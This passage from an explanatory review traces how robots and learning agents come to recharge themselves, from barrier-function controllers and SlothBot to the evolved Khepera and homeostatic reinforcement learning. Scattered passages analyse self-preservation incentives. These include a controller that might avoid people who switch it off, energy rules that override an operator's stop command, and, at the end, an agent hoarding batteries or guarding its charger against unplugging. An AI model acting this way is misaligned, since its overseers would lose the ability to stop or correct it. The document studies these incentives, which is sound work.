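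*Energy Sufficiency in Unknown Environments via Control Barrier Functions* (Fouad, Varadharajan and Beltrame, 2023) provides a more useful test because it compares the constraint with a threshold rule. A simulated robot explored three mazes on a fixed energy budget, with 50 runs of each set-up. Under the constraint, the robot calculated the energy needed to get home along a planned route through the maze. Under the threshold rule, it turned back when its remaining energy fell to a set share of the budget.

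| Speed of return | Threshold | Area explored by the constrained robot, compared with the threshold robot | Threshold robot over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 60% | 20% more | Never |
| 0.5 m/s | 50% | 5% more | Never |
| 0.5 m/s | 30% | 10% less | In numerous runs |
| 0.1 m/s | 30% | 24% less | In most runs |

The 30 per cent threshold let the robot explore more only because it often spent energy the robot needed for the trip home. The constrained robot usually arrived with its budget almost exactly used up. A designer could find a good threshold for one maze and one speed, but would have to find another when either changed. Fouad and colleagues also sent a real rover to map a set of corridors. It came back with its energy budget just spent, and a simulated battery swap then restored the budget. Their method assumes that obstacles don't move.

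Robots that share a charger can get in each other's way. Niu, Nasif and Notomista (2026), in *Safe and Energy-Aware Multi-Robot Density Control*, tested four wheeled robots with simulated batteries for 87 seconds. Their controller based its energy margin on a planned route to the charger around two danger zones, not on a straight line. When one robot ran low, the controller steered two others out of its path, although this took them away from their target. The robot reached the charging area before its charge fell below the reserve. In 100 simulations with ten robots, no robot's charge fell below the reserve.

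Niu and colleagues warn that the method can fail if several robots near a danger zone need to charge at once. Each may have a safe route when the others stand still, but they may not all be able to move together.

A related failure happened with drones. Niu and Notomista (2026), in *Safe and Energy-Aware Decentralized PDE-Constrained Optimization-Based Control of Multi-UAVs*, had four quadcopters fight a simulated fire in a cage 3.5 metres across. The drones put out nearly all of the fire in about 110 seconds and kept its peak area to nearly half of what it would otherwise have been. At around 85 seconds, collision avoidance stopped one drone from going to charge because two others were in the way, which caused the experiment's only breach of the energy limit. Niu and Notomista suggest flying the drones at different heights. Their proof that the controller can always find a permitted command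 covered energy and the burning area, but not the space between drones.

*Energy-Constrained Resilient Multi-Robot Coverage Control* (2025) switches each robot between covering an area, returning to base and recharging. *RSPECT* (2025) plans ahead for drones and the ground vehicles that charge them, and includes a fixed allowance for flights that use more energy than expected.

### SlothBot's thirteen months in the trees

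The longest deployment to come out of robot ecology used a much slower robot. SlothBot, a solar-powered robot about 90 centimetres long, hung from a 30-metre cable in the Atlanta Botanical Garden and recorded temperature, carbon dioxide and other conditions. According to the garden, it moved only when necessary and looked for sunlight when its batteries needed charging. Egerstedt's team installed it in May 2020 and hoped it would last a few months. Georgia Tech (2021) reports that it stayed up for 13 months.

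Egerstedt said that SlothBot had lived "on its own" for more than a year. It got its energy without human help, but students visited for about an hour every week to lower it from the cable and check its motors and batteries. In December it shut down and would not restart until a doctoral student, Carmen Jimenez, removed faulty capacitors and rebuilt its circuits.

The deployment is also weak evidence about barrier functions. Notomista's slides show SlothBot's high-level software as three states: monitoring, sleeping and shut down. Timers and the battery level switch the robot between them, and a low battery leads to shutdown. This is closer to a threshold rule than to the optimiser on the ground robots. The 13 months are better evidence for slow movement, solar power and a cable that keeps the robot off the ground. *Botany Meets Robotics in Alpine Scree Monitoring* (2025), a study of four-legged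 robots for surveying plants, rates SlothBot above drones, wheeled robots and quadrupeds for autonomy, but gives it a low score for resilience and notes that it needs infrastructure.

SlothBot was the starting point for a newer cable robot from Egerstedt's group, now at the University of California, Irvine. *RaccoonBot* (Mendez-Flores, Pourshahidi and Egerstedt, 2025) describes gears that the motor can turn but the wheels can't, so the robot locks in place on the cable if its power fails. The robot searches the cable again when its solar panel produces 20 per cent less than at the best spot it has found. The published tests were short and included ten trips along the cable, a 40-degree climb and five searches for sunlight at 25-minute intervals.

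A drone falls when it loses power, but RaccoonBot's locking gears hold it in place until the sun or a person recharges it. A flat battery is therefore much less dangerous, and the robot's designers have less reason to let recharging outrank other commands.

### Is a constraint safer than a reward for survival?

The energy constraint does not reward surplus charge. A larger margin only gives the robot more freedom to do its task. If the robot were rewarded for every percentage point of charge, it would benefit from staying at the charger. This problem led Steels to put competing lamps in the Brussels arena. Ames and colleagues set an upper limit on charge to prevent overcharging. Notomista and Egerstedt's preference for a full battery favours extra charge, but only up to a similar limit.

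Rewards don't have to encourage hoarding either, since a designer can reward a robot for keeping its battery near a set point. The more important difference is that a reward, unlike a constraint, requires the designer to choose how much weight to give survival relative to the job. The robot may drain its battery to finish a job if the weight is too low, or neglect the job if it is too high.

*FAITH* (2026) applies the same reasoning to learned controllers. During training, the controller earns reward only for its task, while a separate learned filter overrides unsafe actions, so safety and reward don't compete. In a demonstration, a humanoid robot recovered from a light push without hitting nearby boxes. But the filter can make mistakes and has no formal guarantee, and the demonstration did not involve batteries. None of the experiments described here compared an energy constraint with a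 reward for survival, so the case for the constraint rests mainly on how it works.

It also depends on an accurate energy model. Suppose the robot in the worked example is 10 metres from its charger with 30 per cent charge, so its calculated margin is zero. If it actually uses 1.5 per cent per second, the 20-second trip home would use all 30 per cent, including the reserve. From any further away, a robot with a calculated margin of zero would stop short of the charger. The controller would detect the shrinking margin on the way, but the robot would already be moving at full speed and couldn't go any faster.

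A robot's estimate of its distance from base can also be wrong. *EARS-Info* (2026), a system for teams of exploring robots, checks whether each robot has enough charge to return by counting grid squares to the nearest base. The count ignores obstacles, so the real route may be longer. The paper reports no incidents in its tests, but limits this finding to the situations tested.

When the robot is at the charger, the trip home takes no energy, so *h* is just the charge minus the reserve. If a person switches the robot off there, this doesn't violate the constraint, and the controller has no reason to resist. The optimiser also can't act to prevent a future shutdown, because it considers only the present command. A controller that planned hours ahead under the same constraint would lack this protection, and might avoid people who tended to switch it off far from a charger. Its task could also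 give it a reason to stay on, which the energy constraint wouldn't remove.

A more immediate problem for operators is that the energy constraint overrides their orders if those orders are treated as part of the task. When its energy margin reaches zero, the example robot would drive home even if its operator told it to wait, just as some drones make a forced landing that the pilot can't cancel.

The designer could add the operator's stop command as another constraint with no slack, but it would soon conflict with the energy rule. At a margin of 5 per cent, standing still satisfies both. A moment later the margin has shrunk, the energy rule requires the robot to move, and no velocity satisfies both. The designer therefore has to decide in advance which rule takes priority. When no action passes all its checks, *EARS-Info* makes the robot stay where it is, even if this breaks a rule. In *FAITH*,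 the robot instead takes the action with the least predicted harm.

For a slow ground robot, a simpler solution is a stop switch that cuts power to the motors without going through the optimiser. The bumper on the STRANDS robots worked this way.

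## The Khepera robot that evolved to recharge without being rewarded for it

All the robots described so far recharged because a designer wanted them to. *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot* (1996) describes a small wheeled robot whose controller Floreano and Mondada evolved at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne. They scored it only for moving fast and keeping away from walls. The robot scored nothing for charging its battery, and nothing while it stood on the charger. After ten days of artificial evolution, it was crossing its arena at nearly full speed and returning to the charger just before its battery ran out.

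### The arena, the battery and the network

The Khepera was a two-wheeled robot, 55 millimetres across and weighing 70 grams. Its arena measured 40 by 45 centimetres. A 25-centimetre tower in one corner held 15 small lamps, the only light in the room. A patch of black floor under the tower, with a radius of about 8 centimetres, served as the charger.

The experiment used a simulated battery. A full charge lasted 50 steps, or about 20 seconds, and driving onto the black patch restored it instantly. The Khepera's real battery lasted about 40 minutes and took another 30 to recharge, so the same experiment with real charging would have taken about six years. Instead, the robot drew its power through a cable from a workstation, which also ran the controller. Each controller's "life" ended when the simulated battery ran out or after 150 steps.

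The controller was a small neural network, made of units that each add up weighted signals and pass on the result. It had twelve inputs: eight infrared sensors that detected nearby walls, two light sensors, a sensor under the robot that distinguished black floor from grey, and the battery level. These fed five intermediate ("hidden") units. The hidden units also received one another's activity from the previous step, so the robot could respond to what had just happened as well as to what it was sensing. Two output units set the wheel speeds.

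A list of 102 numbers (95 connection strengths and seven thresholds) defined each controller. Floreano and Mondada tested a population of 100 lists, one at a time, on the same robot. Between generations, the workstation swapped sections between some pairs of lists and made small random changes. The numbers stayed fixed throughout each life, so no individual controller learned anything, and any improvement had to come from one generation to the next.

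### Why recharging raised the score

At each step, the controller earned

*V* × (1 − *i*),

where *V* is the average speed of the two wheels and *i* is the reading of the most active infrared sensor, which rises as the robot nears a wall. Both range from 0 to 1. The workstation added up these points over the controller's life and divided the total by 150. It awarded no points on the black patch, although the formula would have given almost none there anyway, because the patch was small and close to two walls.

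This formula doesn't require the robot to go anywhere, because a robot that spins on the spot in the middle of the arena keeps its wheels turning and stays clear of the walls. In *Evolution of neural control structures*, Mondada and Floreano describe a maze experiment with no battery. They used the same formula in early trials and got robots that drove in circles, so they had to add a term that rewarded driving straight. They removed that term for the recharging experiment.

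The battery made circling a poor strategy this time. Floreano and Mondada estimated that the highest possible score in the arena was about 0.7, given the robot's speed and the layout. Suppose an excellent robot averages 0.7 points per step away from the charger. If it never recharges, it scores for 50 steps and finishes with 50 × 0.7 / 150, or about 0.23. Now suppose it reaches the charger with five steps of charge left and spends five steps there before leaving.

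| Visits to the charger | Length of life | Steps that earn points | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 steps | 50 | 0.23 |
| One | 100 steps | 95 | 0.44 |
| Two | 150 steps | 140 | 0.65 |

Recharging twice could nearly triple a robot's score. Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, point out that a robot had to return to the charger at least twice to keep moving for all 150 steps. If it never recharged, it would score only 0.33 even if it earned a full point, which was impossible, at every step before its battery ran out.

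The advantage of recharging depended on how long a life could last. If Floreano and Mondada had ended every life after 50 steps and divided the total score by 50, a robot that ignored the charger could have scored 0.7. One that spent five steps on the charger would have scored 0.63, so selection would have worked against recharging. The limit on life length had the same effect as the horizon in the earlier worked example.

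The habit could also start by accident. A robot that happened to cross the black patch after 30 steps would live 30 steps longer, which was worth up to 0.14 points. It didn't need to recognise the charger or stop there, because the recharge was instant. Selection could then favour controllers that crossed the patch more often, and later those that wasted less time on it.

### What the best robot did

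The run lasted 240 generations, or 24,000 lives. The researchers occasionally went into the room to replace burnt-out bulbs, but otherwise left the robot alone. According to Mondada and Floreano, the lives of the best controllers reached the 150-step limit after 150 generations. Later generations spent less time on the charger, and scores were still rising when the run ended.

Floreano and Mondada then tested the best controller from the last generation. They fitted the robot with a "helmet" that worked out its position from laser beams, so they could compare where it was with its battery level and the activity of each unit in the network. The robot drove in long, nearly straight lines and turned right at each wall. After three or four turns, it headed for the charger and arrived with about 10 per cent of its charge left, enough for five more steps. *Evolutionary Neurocontrollers for Autonomous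 Mobile Robots*, a later review by Floreano and Mondada, puts the margin at two or three steps. The robot immediately turned round and left the charger, and it spent about 90 per cent of its time elsewhere.

To test whether the battery level controlled this behaviour, the researchers started the robot from four places equally far from the charger, first with a full battery and then with 12 per cent charge. It avoided the charger when the battery was full and drove straight there when it was low. The Khepera's battery level was a number in the workstation, so changing it didn't affect the motors or the other sensors. The same test on Grey Walter's Elsie would have been harder to interpret.

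From a few starting positions, the robot missed the charger, usually by a few millimetres and at most by 3 centimetres. It could reach the charger from those positions if it was already moving when it passed through them, because the hidden units then carried over some activity from earlier steps.

Two other tests removed the things the robot steered by. With the light off, it drove normally at first but spent its last 18 steps circling in the middle of the arena. Since 18 steps is about a third of a full charge, Floreano and Mondada concluded that the robot normally starts to steer for the charger at around that level. In the other test, they removed the black paint and stopped the battery from recharging. The robot drove to the usual corner and moved around there until its charge ran out.

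### Looking for hunger in the network

Floreano and Mondada also tried to find the part of the network that sent the robot back to the charger. One hidden unit, which they labelled v_h4, stayed low while the robot explored, apart from a couple of steps after each turn. When the battery ran low, the unit's activity rose steadily until the robot reached the charger. Two other units were almost always active except near walls, and probably kept the robot driving straight and avoiding obstacles.

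The researchers then placed the robot at regularly spaced points in the arena and measured the activity of v_h4 at each. The activity varied with the robot's position, and the pattern changed when the robot faced the other way. They interpreted this as an internal map of the arena. Floreano and Keller compare the activity to that of cells in a rat's hippocampus that respond to the animal's location, and of others that respond to the direction of its head.

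Floreano and Mondada limit this comparison to function. For the map measurements, they had fixed the signals that the hidden units send one another at average values, so the unit could respond only to what the sensors were detecting at that moment. The brightness of the lamp and the closeness of the walls vary across the arena, so a unit that combined those readings could produce a similar pattern without storing a map.

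It is also uncertain whether the unit, v_h4, tracks the battery. In the map measurements, its activity was very similar with a full battery and a low one. Floreano and Mondada suggested that it tracked the battery only while the robot was moving freely, but in a later review they wrote that the network takes account of charge "elsewhere". Silencing v_h4 alone might have settled the question. They instead cut all the connections among the hidden units, which left the robot unable to navigate properly, so the result is weak evidence about recharging in particular.

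### What the designers supplied, and where the method struggled

Although Floreano and Mondada didn't reward recharging, they made it fairly easy to discover. They gave the robot a battery sensor and a floor sensor, put the only lamp directly above the charger, and made charging instant. They kept the arena small enough for a robot driving at random to come across the charger now and then. They left the robot's use of these features to evolution.

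A repeat run with different random starting values reached a similar standard in only 150 generations, so the first result wasn't due to chance. However, when the researchers put small round obstacles in the arena from the start, the robots did not learn to reach the charger regularly. The researchers then added obstacles only after the robots could already find the charger. This experiment lasted almost 1,000 hours, about four times as long as the original, but even the best robots could reach the charger from only a very few starting positions.

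Mondada and Floreano considered time the main drawback of evolving controllers on a real robot. Damage was another, because the first controllers behave at random. A Khepera can hit a wall at top speed unharmed, but a crash at the equivalent speed would wreck a robot 20 times its size.

Simulation avoids both problems, and it gave a better result with obstacles. In *Evolving Symbolic Controllers*, Godzik, Schoenauer and Sebag (2003) evolved simulated Kheperas in a variant of the experiment. Controllers that had evolved in an empty arena never reached the charger if an obstacle was in the way, but those that evolved with obstacles from the start did almost as well as controllers in the empty arena. The two teams used different networks and selection methods, so it's hard to say why only one succeeded. But leaving recharging out of the score evidently didn't make the real robot's failure unavoidable.

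### One score, several ways to recharge

In *Noise and the Pursuit of Complexity*, Seth repeated the experiment in simulation with the same scoring formula and type of network. He varied the amount of noise, meaning random errors in the robot's sensor readings and movements, and random differences in things like the arena's size. A successful run with high noise took about an hour on one computer.

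Robots evolved with high noise and robots evolved with low noise both scored well, and their paths in the normal arena looked similar. Seth then analysed six robots of each kind. When he removed the charger, the high-noise robots searched the area where it used to be. When he removed the light, they began to circle, as the original Khepera had. In both cases, the low-noise robots kept driving in straight lines and turning at walls. In a predictable arena, this route happened to take them over the charger often enough.

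Recordings from the networks supported this. More hidden units responded to light and battery level in the high-noise robots, while the low-noise robots seemed to rely mainly on the infrared sensors that detected walls. Seth also tested one robot of each kind with the walls removed. The low-noise robot reached the charger only once in a series of trials. The high-noise robot reached it considerably more often, though it did worse than usual.

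The low-noise robots therefore recharged repeatedly without anything resembling hunger, because their route kept them running and a low battery didn't make them go to the charger. Their controllers were also useless outside the simulation, whereas the high-noise controllers worked on real Kheperas without adjustment. When the arena and the sensor readings varied randomly between trials, a fixed route was unreliable, so robots that used the light and the battery sensor had the advantage.

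Godzik and colleagues also made a fixed route impractical, by moving the charger to a random place for each trial. They removed the floor sensor, so the robot had to use the light to find the charger. A full battery lasted 285 steps, and recharging took up to 100. As in the original experiment, the robot scored for speed only when it was off the charger. The researchers ran evolution ten times for each of four types of controller.

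Most of the controllers that directly steered the robot kept it near the charger. According to the 2003 paper, they sent it into the charging area at random. Godzik (2005), in the doctoral thesis *Approches évolutionnaires pour la robotique modulaire et anticipatoire*, says instead that they sent it in when the battery was low, though not always at the same level.

The most successful controllers chose among four behaviours that the researchers had evolved beforehand, such as avoiding obstacles and stopping. These robots explored until their charge was dangerously low, went to the light, and stayed there until they were almost fully charged. They averaged a score of about 6,440, roughly double the 3,200 that a robot could score by only avoiding obstacles until its battery ran out.

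Each strategy had weaknesses. When the researchers tripled the size of the arena, the best explorers lost about an eighth of their score because they failed to turn back in time, while some of the robots that stayed near the charger lost only a few per cent. When charging took twice as long, the explorers waited until they were full, but the robots that steered directly never stopped to charge, and many ran out of power. A score that makes recharging worthwhile therefore leaves much undecided, including how far the robot goes from the charger and whether it waits for a full battery.

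### Moving the light

In the original arena, the lamp was the only landmark that showed where the charger was. In *Evolutionary Re-Adaptation of Neurocontrollers in Changing Environments*, Floreano moved the lamp to another corner and left the charger where it was. When its battery was low, the best robot drove to the lamp and wandered beneath it until its charge ran out. Floreano thinks it was probably looking for the black floor. When he left the lamp in place but turned off the recharging, the robot stayed on the black patch until it had no charge left.

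No individual robot could correct this mistake, because its network didn't change during its life, but the population could correct it by evolving further. Floreano took the controllers from generation 240 and evolved them for another 80 generations with the lamp in each of the three other corners. Within 20 generations, the best robots were doing as well as they had in the original arena. The first run had taken about 250 hours, or roughly an hour per generation, so 20 generations would take about a day of robot time.

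Populations adapted fastest when the lamp was in the corner diagonally opposite the charger. Floreano suggests that only a few connections had to change, because the robot could reverse its response to the light and drive away from it. He then put the lamp back above the charger and resumed evolution with one of the adapted populations. Scores dropped very little, so the controllers had kept what earlier generations had acquired.

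This flexibility depended on variety among the controllers. In generation 240, the population still included some that did poorly with the lamp in its original place but well with it in one of the new places. Selection makes the controllers more alike, which leaves fewer such alternatives. When Floreano returned the lamp to its first position, the population's average score no longer improved from one generation to the next. He doubted that a standard evolutionary method could keep adapting indefinitely.

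### A drive to survive, or a skill for one arena?

Floreano and Mondada describe the return to the charger as one of several "sub-goals created by the agent itself", and several of their results support this. The robot went to the charger when its battery was low and avoided it when the battery was full. It reached the charger by different routes, timed its return according to its location, and searched when it didn't find what it needed. On the definition used here, the robot had a self-maintenance drive, and the drive was instrumental because charging helped only by giving the robot more time to score.

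Floreano and Mondada also call the score a "general survival criterion", which is less convincing. The formula measures speed and distance from walls, and survival mattered only because a robot with a flat battery stopped earning points. They suggested a follow-up that would drop the score and copy the robots that lived longest. A robot that parked on the black patch for all 150 steps would then do as well as any other. Steels's competing lamps were meant to solve this problem.

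The other reading is that evolution produced a skill that worked in one arena. The robot was drawn to a lamp when its battery was low, just as Elsie was supposed to be. If someone had moved the lamp away from the charger, the robot ran out of power beside the lamp. It had no other way to find electricity and couldn't learn one. It had no information about its score, so the network could not calculate whether recharging was worthwhile. If the researchers had cut every life to 50 steps, the same robot would presumably still have gone back to the charger when its battery was low, even though each visit would have lowered its score.

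The two readings are compatible if we drop the word "survive" from the first. The Khepera's behaviour depended on its battery in a way that the low-noise robots' did not, so it was not just following a lucky route. But it had only a tendency to approach a particular light at low charge. That tendency was useful because of the scoring and selection, which were outside the robot. This matters for the later question of when learned agents come to preserve themselves, because an agent can acquire such a habit without representing its own survival.

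The experiment offers no evidence about whether such a robot would resist being switched off. The workstation ended every life after 150 steps, however well the robot was doing, and took over the wheels for five seconds before the next one began. The network had no input for the robot's age, and nothing the robot did could delay the end, so a tendency to avoid shutdown would not have improved a controller's score. The robot could, however, sense its charge running low and drive somewhere to recharge.

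## Agents rewarded for keeping their bodies in balance

The Khepera's controller evolved but did not change during the robot's lifetime. Researchers in Japan, led by the neuroscientist Kenji Doya, combined evolution with learning in the Cyber Rodents, wheeled robots that caught their own batteries. Doya regarded hunger, thirst and pain as mechanisms that keep an animal alive. He thought something like them could be useful to a robot only if it learned for itself and its performance affected whether it stayed switched on.

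### Catching batteries and exchanging genes

The Cyber Rodent was a robot 22 centimetres long, with a camera, infrared sensors and a magnetic jaw that latched onto battery packs. It could also send its "genes", a set of numbers in its software, to another robot by infrared. In one experiment, a robot received a reward whenever it caught a pack and recharged. It started by sending random commands to its wheels, gradually linked the reward to what it had just sensed and done, and eventually drove straight to the nearest pack.

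The genes controlled how the robot learned, including how quickly it updated its memory and how widely it explored. After a learning period, the researchers counted the battery packs each robot caught and bred the next generation from the best. They ran this evolution in simulation, then confirmed that the evolved settings helped real Cyber Rodents learn. The researchers built in the drive itself by choosing to reward catching battery packs.

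MIT Technology Review's *I, Rodent* (2004) describes a robot that sat still while others looked for batteries or circled each other. "That one is lazy," Doya told the magazine, explaining that it didn't spend energy to get a reward. The article doesn't mention whether the robot had foraged before or how full its battery was, so this is only an anecdote. But a robot gets no reward to learn from if it sits still and never catches a battery pack.

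In later studies, the team let the rewards evolve too. They used *embodied evolution*, in which robots carry their own genes and pass them on when they meet. Nothing outside the robots oversees the process, as *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics* explains. In *Darwinian embodied evolution of the learning ability for survival* (2011), Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya had each robot host several virtual agents that took turns running. The agents learned basic survival behaviours during their lives, while evolution set their rewards, their learning settings and the rule for choosing between behaviours. The *Adaptive Systems Group* page from OIST, Doya's institute in Okinawa, reports that the population acquired rewards that helped it survive and reproduce.

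Elfwing and Doya (2014), in *Emergence of Polymorphic Mating Strategies in Robot Colonies*, used the same approach in simulation. The evolved rewards were extra signals that sped up learning. The researchers had already divided the robots' lives into foraging, waiting for a mate and mating, so evolution adjusted the rewards for foraging but did not create it as a separate activity.

Four simulated robots shared an arena 2.5 metres wide with between 4 and 16 energy sources. Robots reproduced by meeting and exchanging genes, with no score to select the parents, and the more energy a robot had at that moment, the more likely it was to produce offspring. After 1,000 generations, the robots differed in what they did when they could see both an energy source and the tail-lamp of another robot. "Foragers" always went for the energy, while "trackers" waited for the other robot to turn round if their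 own energy was above a threshold.

In one mixed population, the foragers spent 78 per cent of their lives foraging and the trackers 58 per cent, but the foragers had only slightly more energy when they mated (0.81 of the maximum, compared with 0.77). Of 70 populations, 33 consisted mainly of foragers, 28 mainly of trackers, and nine were mixed. Selection for offspring therefore did not produce a single level of energy that counted as enough.

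*Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025) describes a newer simulation that leaves more to evolution. Each agent inherits a set of reward weights, including one for eating, and learns to move in ways that earn the most reward. It dies if its energy falls below zero. An agent that inherits too low a weight for food has little reason to learn to eat, and will probably starve before it leaves many offspring. Each agent's reward for food is fixed from birth, like a built-in drive, but no designer chose its size, so it isn't clearly either "built-in" or "instrumental".

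Evolution can also weaken a drive that a designer put in. *The value of information and the emergence of communication* (2026) evolved controllers for e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots. The designers had set the influence of hunger on exploration at 0.6. Three runs of evolution reduced it to 0.48, 0.13 and −0.19, so in the last case hunger made the robot slightly less likely to explore. The influence of obstacles on avoidance also fell in all three runs.

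### Reward as a return to the set point

*Homeostatic reinforcement learning* ties the reward to the state of the body, unlike a reward for every battery caught, which the robot gets regardless of how much charge it needs. Keramati and Gutkin (2014) proposed the approach in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* as a theory of how animals learn, and other researchers have since used it to train artificial agents.

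In this theory, drive is a number: the distance between the body's present state and its set point. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces that distance:

reward = distance before − distance after.

Suppose an agent's energy has a set point of 100 and a meal adds 20. At an energy level of 40, the meal cuts the distance to the set point from 60 to 40, so the reward is +20. At 95, the meal raises the level to 115, so the distance grows from 5 to 15 and the reward is −10. A reward for energy gained would be +20 both times.

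A designer can also subtract the agent's distance from the set point as a penalty at every step. The two versions favour the same meals, but they give the agent different rewards for staying as it is.

| Reward scheme | Meal at level 40 | Meal at level 95 | 100 steps spent at level 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in distance from set point | +20 | −10 | 0 |
| Penalty equal to distance, every step | Penalty drops from 60 to 40 per step | Penalty rises from 5 to 15 per step | −1,000 |
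| Energy gained | +20 | +20 | 0 |

Under the second scheme, an agent that falls just short of its set point accumulates more penalty the longer it runs. Unless the designer adds a penalty for dying, the agent would earn a higher total reward by stopping early, which is the opposite of a self-maintenance drive. In *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2021) compared several definitions of the reward and found that rewarding reductions in distance from the set point worked best.

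Keramati and Gutkin's full formula covers several needs at once by raising each gap to a power *n*, adding the results and taking the *m*-th root of the sum. If *n* > *m* > 1, food is worth more to a hungrier animal. With *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, for example, a single gap is squared, so the meal is worth 60² − 40² = 2,000 at level 40 and 30² − 10² = 800 at level 70. Needs also affect each other. If the agent at level 40 is also 80 points short of water, the meal is worth only about 750, because thirst now accounts for most of the drive.

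The theory works only if later rewards count for less. Without discounting, an agent's total reward is its starting distance from the set point minus its final distance, whatever happens in between. Suppose an agent with a set point of 100 starts an eight-hour period at 40. It can recharge to 100 at once and stay there, or stay at 40 and recharge in the last minute, and both plans earn 60. With a discount factor of 0.9 per hour, recharging at once still earns 60, but waiting earns only about 26. Keramati and Gutkin prove that, with discounting, the behaviour that earns the most reward also keeps the discounted distance from the set point as small as possible.

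A homeostatic agent is rewarded for recharging. Wawerla and Vaughan's office robot was rewarded for work instead, so steep discounting of future rewards could make recharging pointless for it.

### Behaviours that nobody specified

A single reward of this kind can produce several behaviours. Yoshida (2018) trained simulated agents, in some cases using visual input, to keep their essential variables steady. The agents learned to eat food and avoid poison without a separate reward for either. The 2021 comparison also found adaptive behaviour at the level of motor commands. Yoshida, Kanazawa and Kuniyoshi (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and neural architecture for behavioural homeostasis*, worked on scaling the method up from small experiments to rich sensory input and continuous movement. *Unexpected Capability of Homeostasis for Open-ended Learning* reports that agents can keep acquiring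 new skills from bodily information and motivation alone.

The agent's behavior was unspecified only in a limited sense. The researchers chose the variables, the set points and the world in which food and poison affected those variables, but they didn't have to describe the agent's movements or write a rule for each thing it might meet.

Having several needs also gives an agent a reason to leave its charger, as the competing lamps did for Steels's robots in Brussels. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022) put agents in a grid where each resource was concentrated in a different area. An agent that stayed in one area could bring one variable to its set point, but the others kept running down, so it had to move on. As the title indicates, agents built from separate modules coped better with competing needs.

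### Linking one agent's drive to another's

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025), agents rewarded for keeping their own bodies in balance did not learn to help each other. The paper models an experiment in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the possessor, has food and must either eat it or pass it to a partner that cannot feed itself. Each agent has either high or low energy. At each step, an agent with high energy has a 10 per cent chance of dropping to low energy, and it stays there until it is fed. The run ends after 2,000 steps, or sooner if either agent has low energy for ten steps in a row.

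The possessor rarely passed food when its reward depended only on its own energy, and the runs stayed short. Letting it observe the partner's energy made little difference. Sharing appeared only when Yoshida and Man added half of the partner's drive to the possessor's own, so that the partner's hunger reduced the possessor's reward. With this change, a possessor that couldn't observe its partner's energy passed food so often that it in effect oversupplied the partner, while one that could observe it was better at passing food when the partner's energy was low.

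The selfish possessor's behaviour is also relevant to self-preservation. The run ended for both agents when the partner starved, so sharing would have kept the possessor running for much longer. But a possessor that eats at every step stays at high energy, and its distance from the set point never changes, so it earns no more reward in 2,000 steps than in 20. Yoshida and Man rewarded the agents for being in balance. If they had given a point for every step of survival, the possessor might have learned to share without any link between the drives.

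The same formula implies that a homeostatic agent loses no reward if it is switched off at its set point, but loses the reward for its next meal if it is switched off while hungry. An agent rewarded for energy gained would lose the reward from future meals in either case. The experiment didn't test this, because it didn't include an off switch.

In a second world, the possessor had to fetch food from one end of a row of five squares and carry it to the partner at the other end. Energy now varied continuously around a set point of 0. Each agent lost 0.003 per step and gained 0.1 per meal. The run ended if either agent's energy went above 1 or below −1, so overfeeding could also end it.

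In one version of this test, the possessor saw the partner's energy only through an "expression", five numbers that the simulation calculated from that energy. The simulation used the same formula for the possessor's own energy, so the possessor could learn what expressions meant by practising on itself.

| What the possessor had | Average length of run, after practice |
|---|---|
| Information about the partner, but no link between drives | 342 to 356 steps |
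| Linked drives only | 2,147 steps |
| Linked drives and information about the partner | 2,625 to 2,812 steps |

A partner that started at its set point and received no food would starve after about 333 steps, so the agents without a link evidently did almost nothing to help it. The averages for linked agents are less precise, with margins of error of several hundred steps. Yoshida and Man were surprised that linked agents kept the partner alive for more than 1,100 steps on average even when they had no practice and misread its expressions.

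A link like this could in principle tie a robot's reward to a person's condition. In the version with expressions, the possessor's reward depended on the energy it inferred from its partner's expression. The simulation always calculated that expression from the partner's true energy, so the possessor could improve it only by feeding the partner. But a person can hide distress or be made to look content, and a robot rewarded on appearances would then have the wrong incentive. The researchers also chose the weight of one half themselves, and a lower one might not have been enough.

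### Making machines vulnerable

Yoshida and Man draw on a 2019 proposal by Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio for "feeling machines", which combines homeostasis with soft robotics. On this view, the variables an agent regulates should matter to whether its body works, rather than being arbitrary numbers. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), an earlier version of the food-sharing study, calls a body *vulnerable* if its condition affects its ability to look after itself, so that an agent in poor condition is less able to recover.

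A robot vacuum is vulnerable only in a limited way, since it drives to its dock about as well at 15 per cent charge as at 50, and stops at zero. Grey Walter's robot Elsie was more vulnerable, because a fading battery probably made its charging hutch harder to find.

In Yoshida and Man's third environment, two agents moved freely around a field and collected food, but either one became unable to move if its energy fell below −0.7. Random accidents, about one every 2,000 steps for each agent, also dropped an agent's energy to that level. An immobile agent could recover only if its partner brought it food. Only agents with linked drives learned to feed their partners in this way.

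Vulnerability makes the reward depend on something real, but it doesn't make an agent safer to work with. If low energy makes recovery harder, a vulnerable agent does better by staying well away from the limit, so it has more reason than a robot vacuum to keep a reserve.

### Do set points prevent hoarding?

A common argument for set points is that they define how much is enough. Pihlakas (2024), in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, argues that bounded goals reduce the incentive for extreme actions, because too much of a resource lowers the score just as too little does. For energy inside the body, this follows from the formula, as the meal at level 95 shows. It also seems to hold in practice. In *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024), an agent learned to keep two resources near set points of 1 and 2, and the levels stayed there however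 long the simulation ran.

Stores outside the body are different, because the formula doesn't count them. Suppose a robot has a set point of 100, uses 1 point per step, and sometimes loses access to its charger for 60 steps. It can collect spare battery packs beforehand, each worth 20 points, and it uses one whenever it falls 20 points below the set point. Without spares, it ends up 60 points short. One spare limits the worst shortfall to 40, and two limit it to 20. A third is useless, because the charger is working again by the time the robot would need it.

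But if the outage could last 600 steps, the robot would have a use for 29 packs. Its battery would never go above 100, yet it would have 580 points of energy stored on the floor. It might do even better by guarding the charger so that nobody could unplug it. The set point limits how much energy the robot uses at any moment, but how much it gathers depends on how unreliable the supply is, how much effort gathering takes and how far into the future its reward extends.

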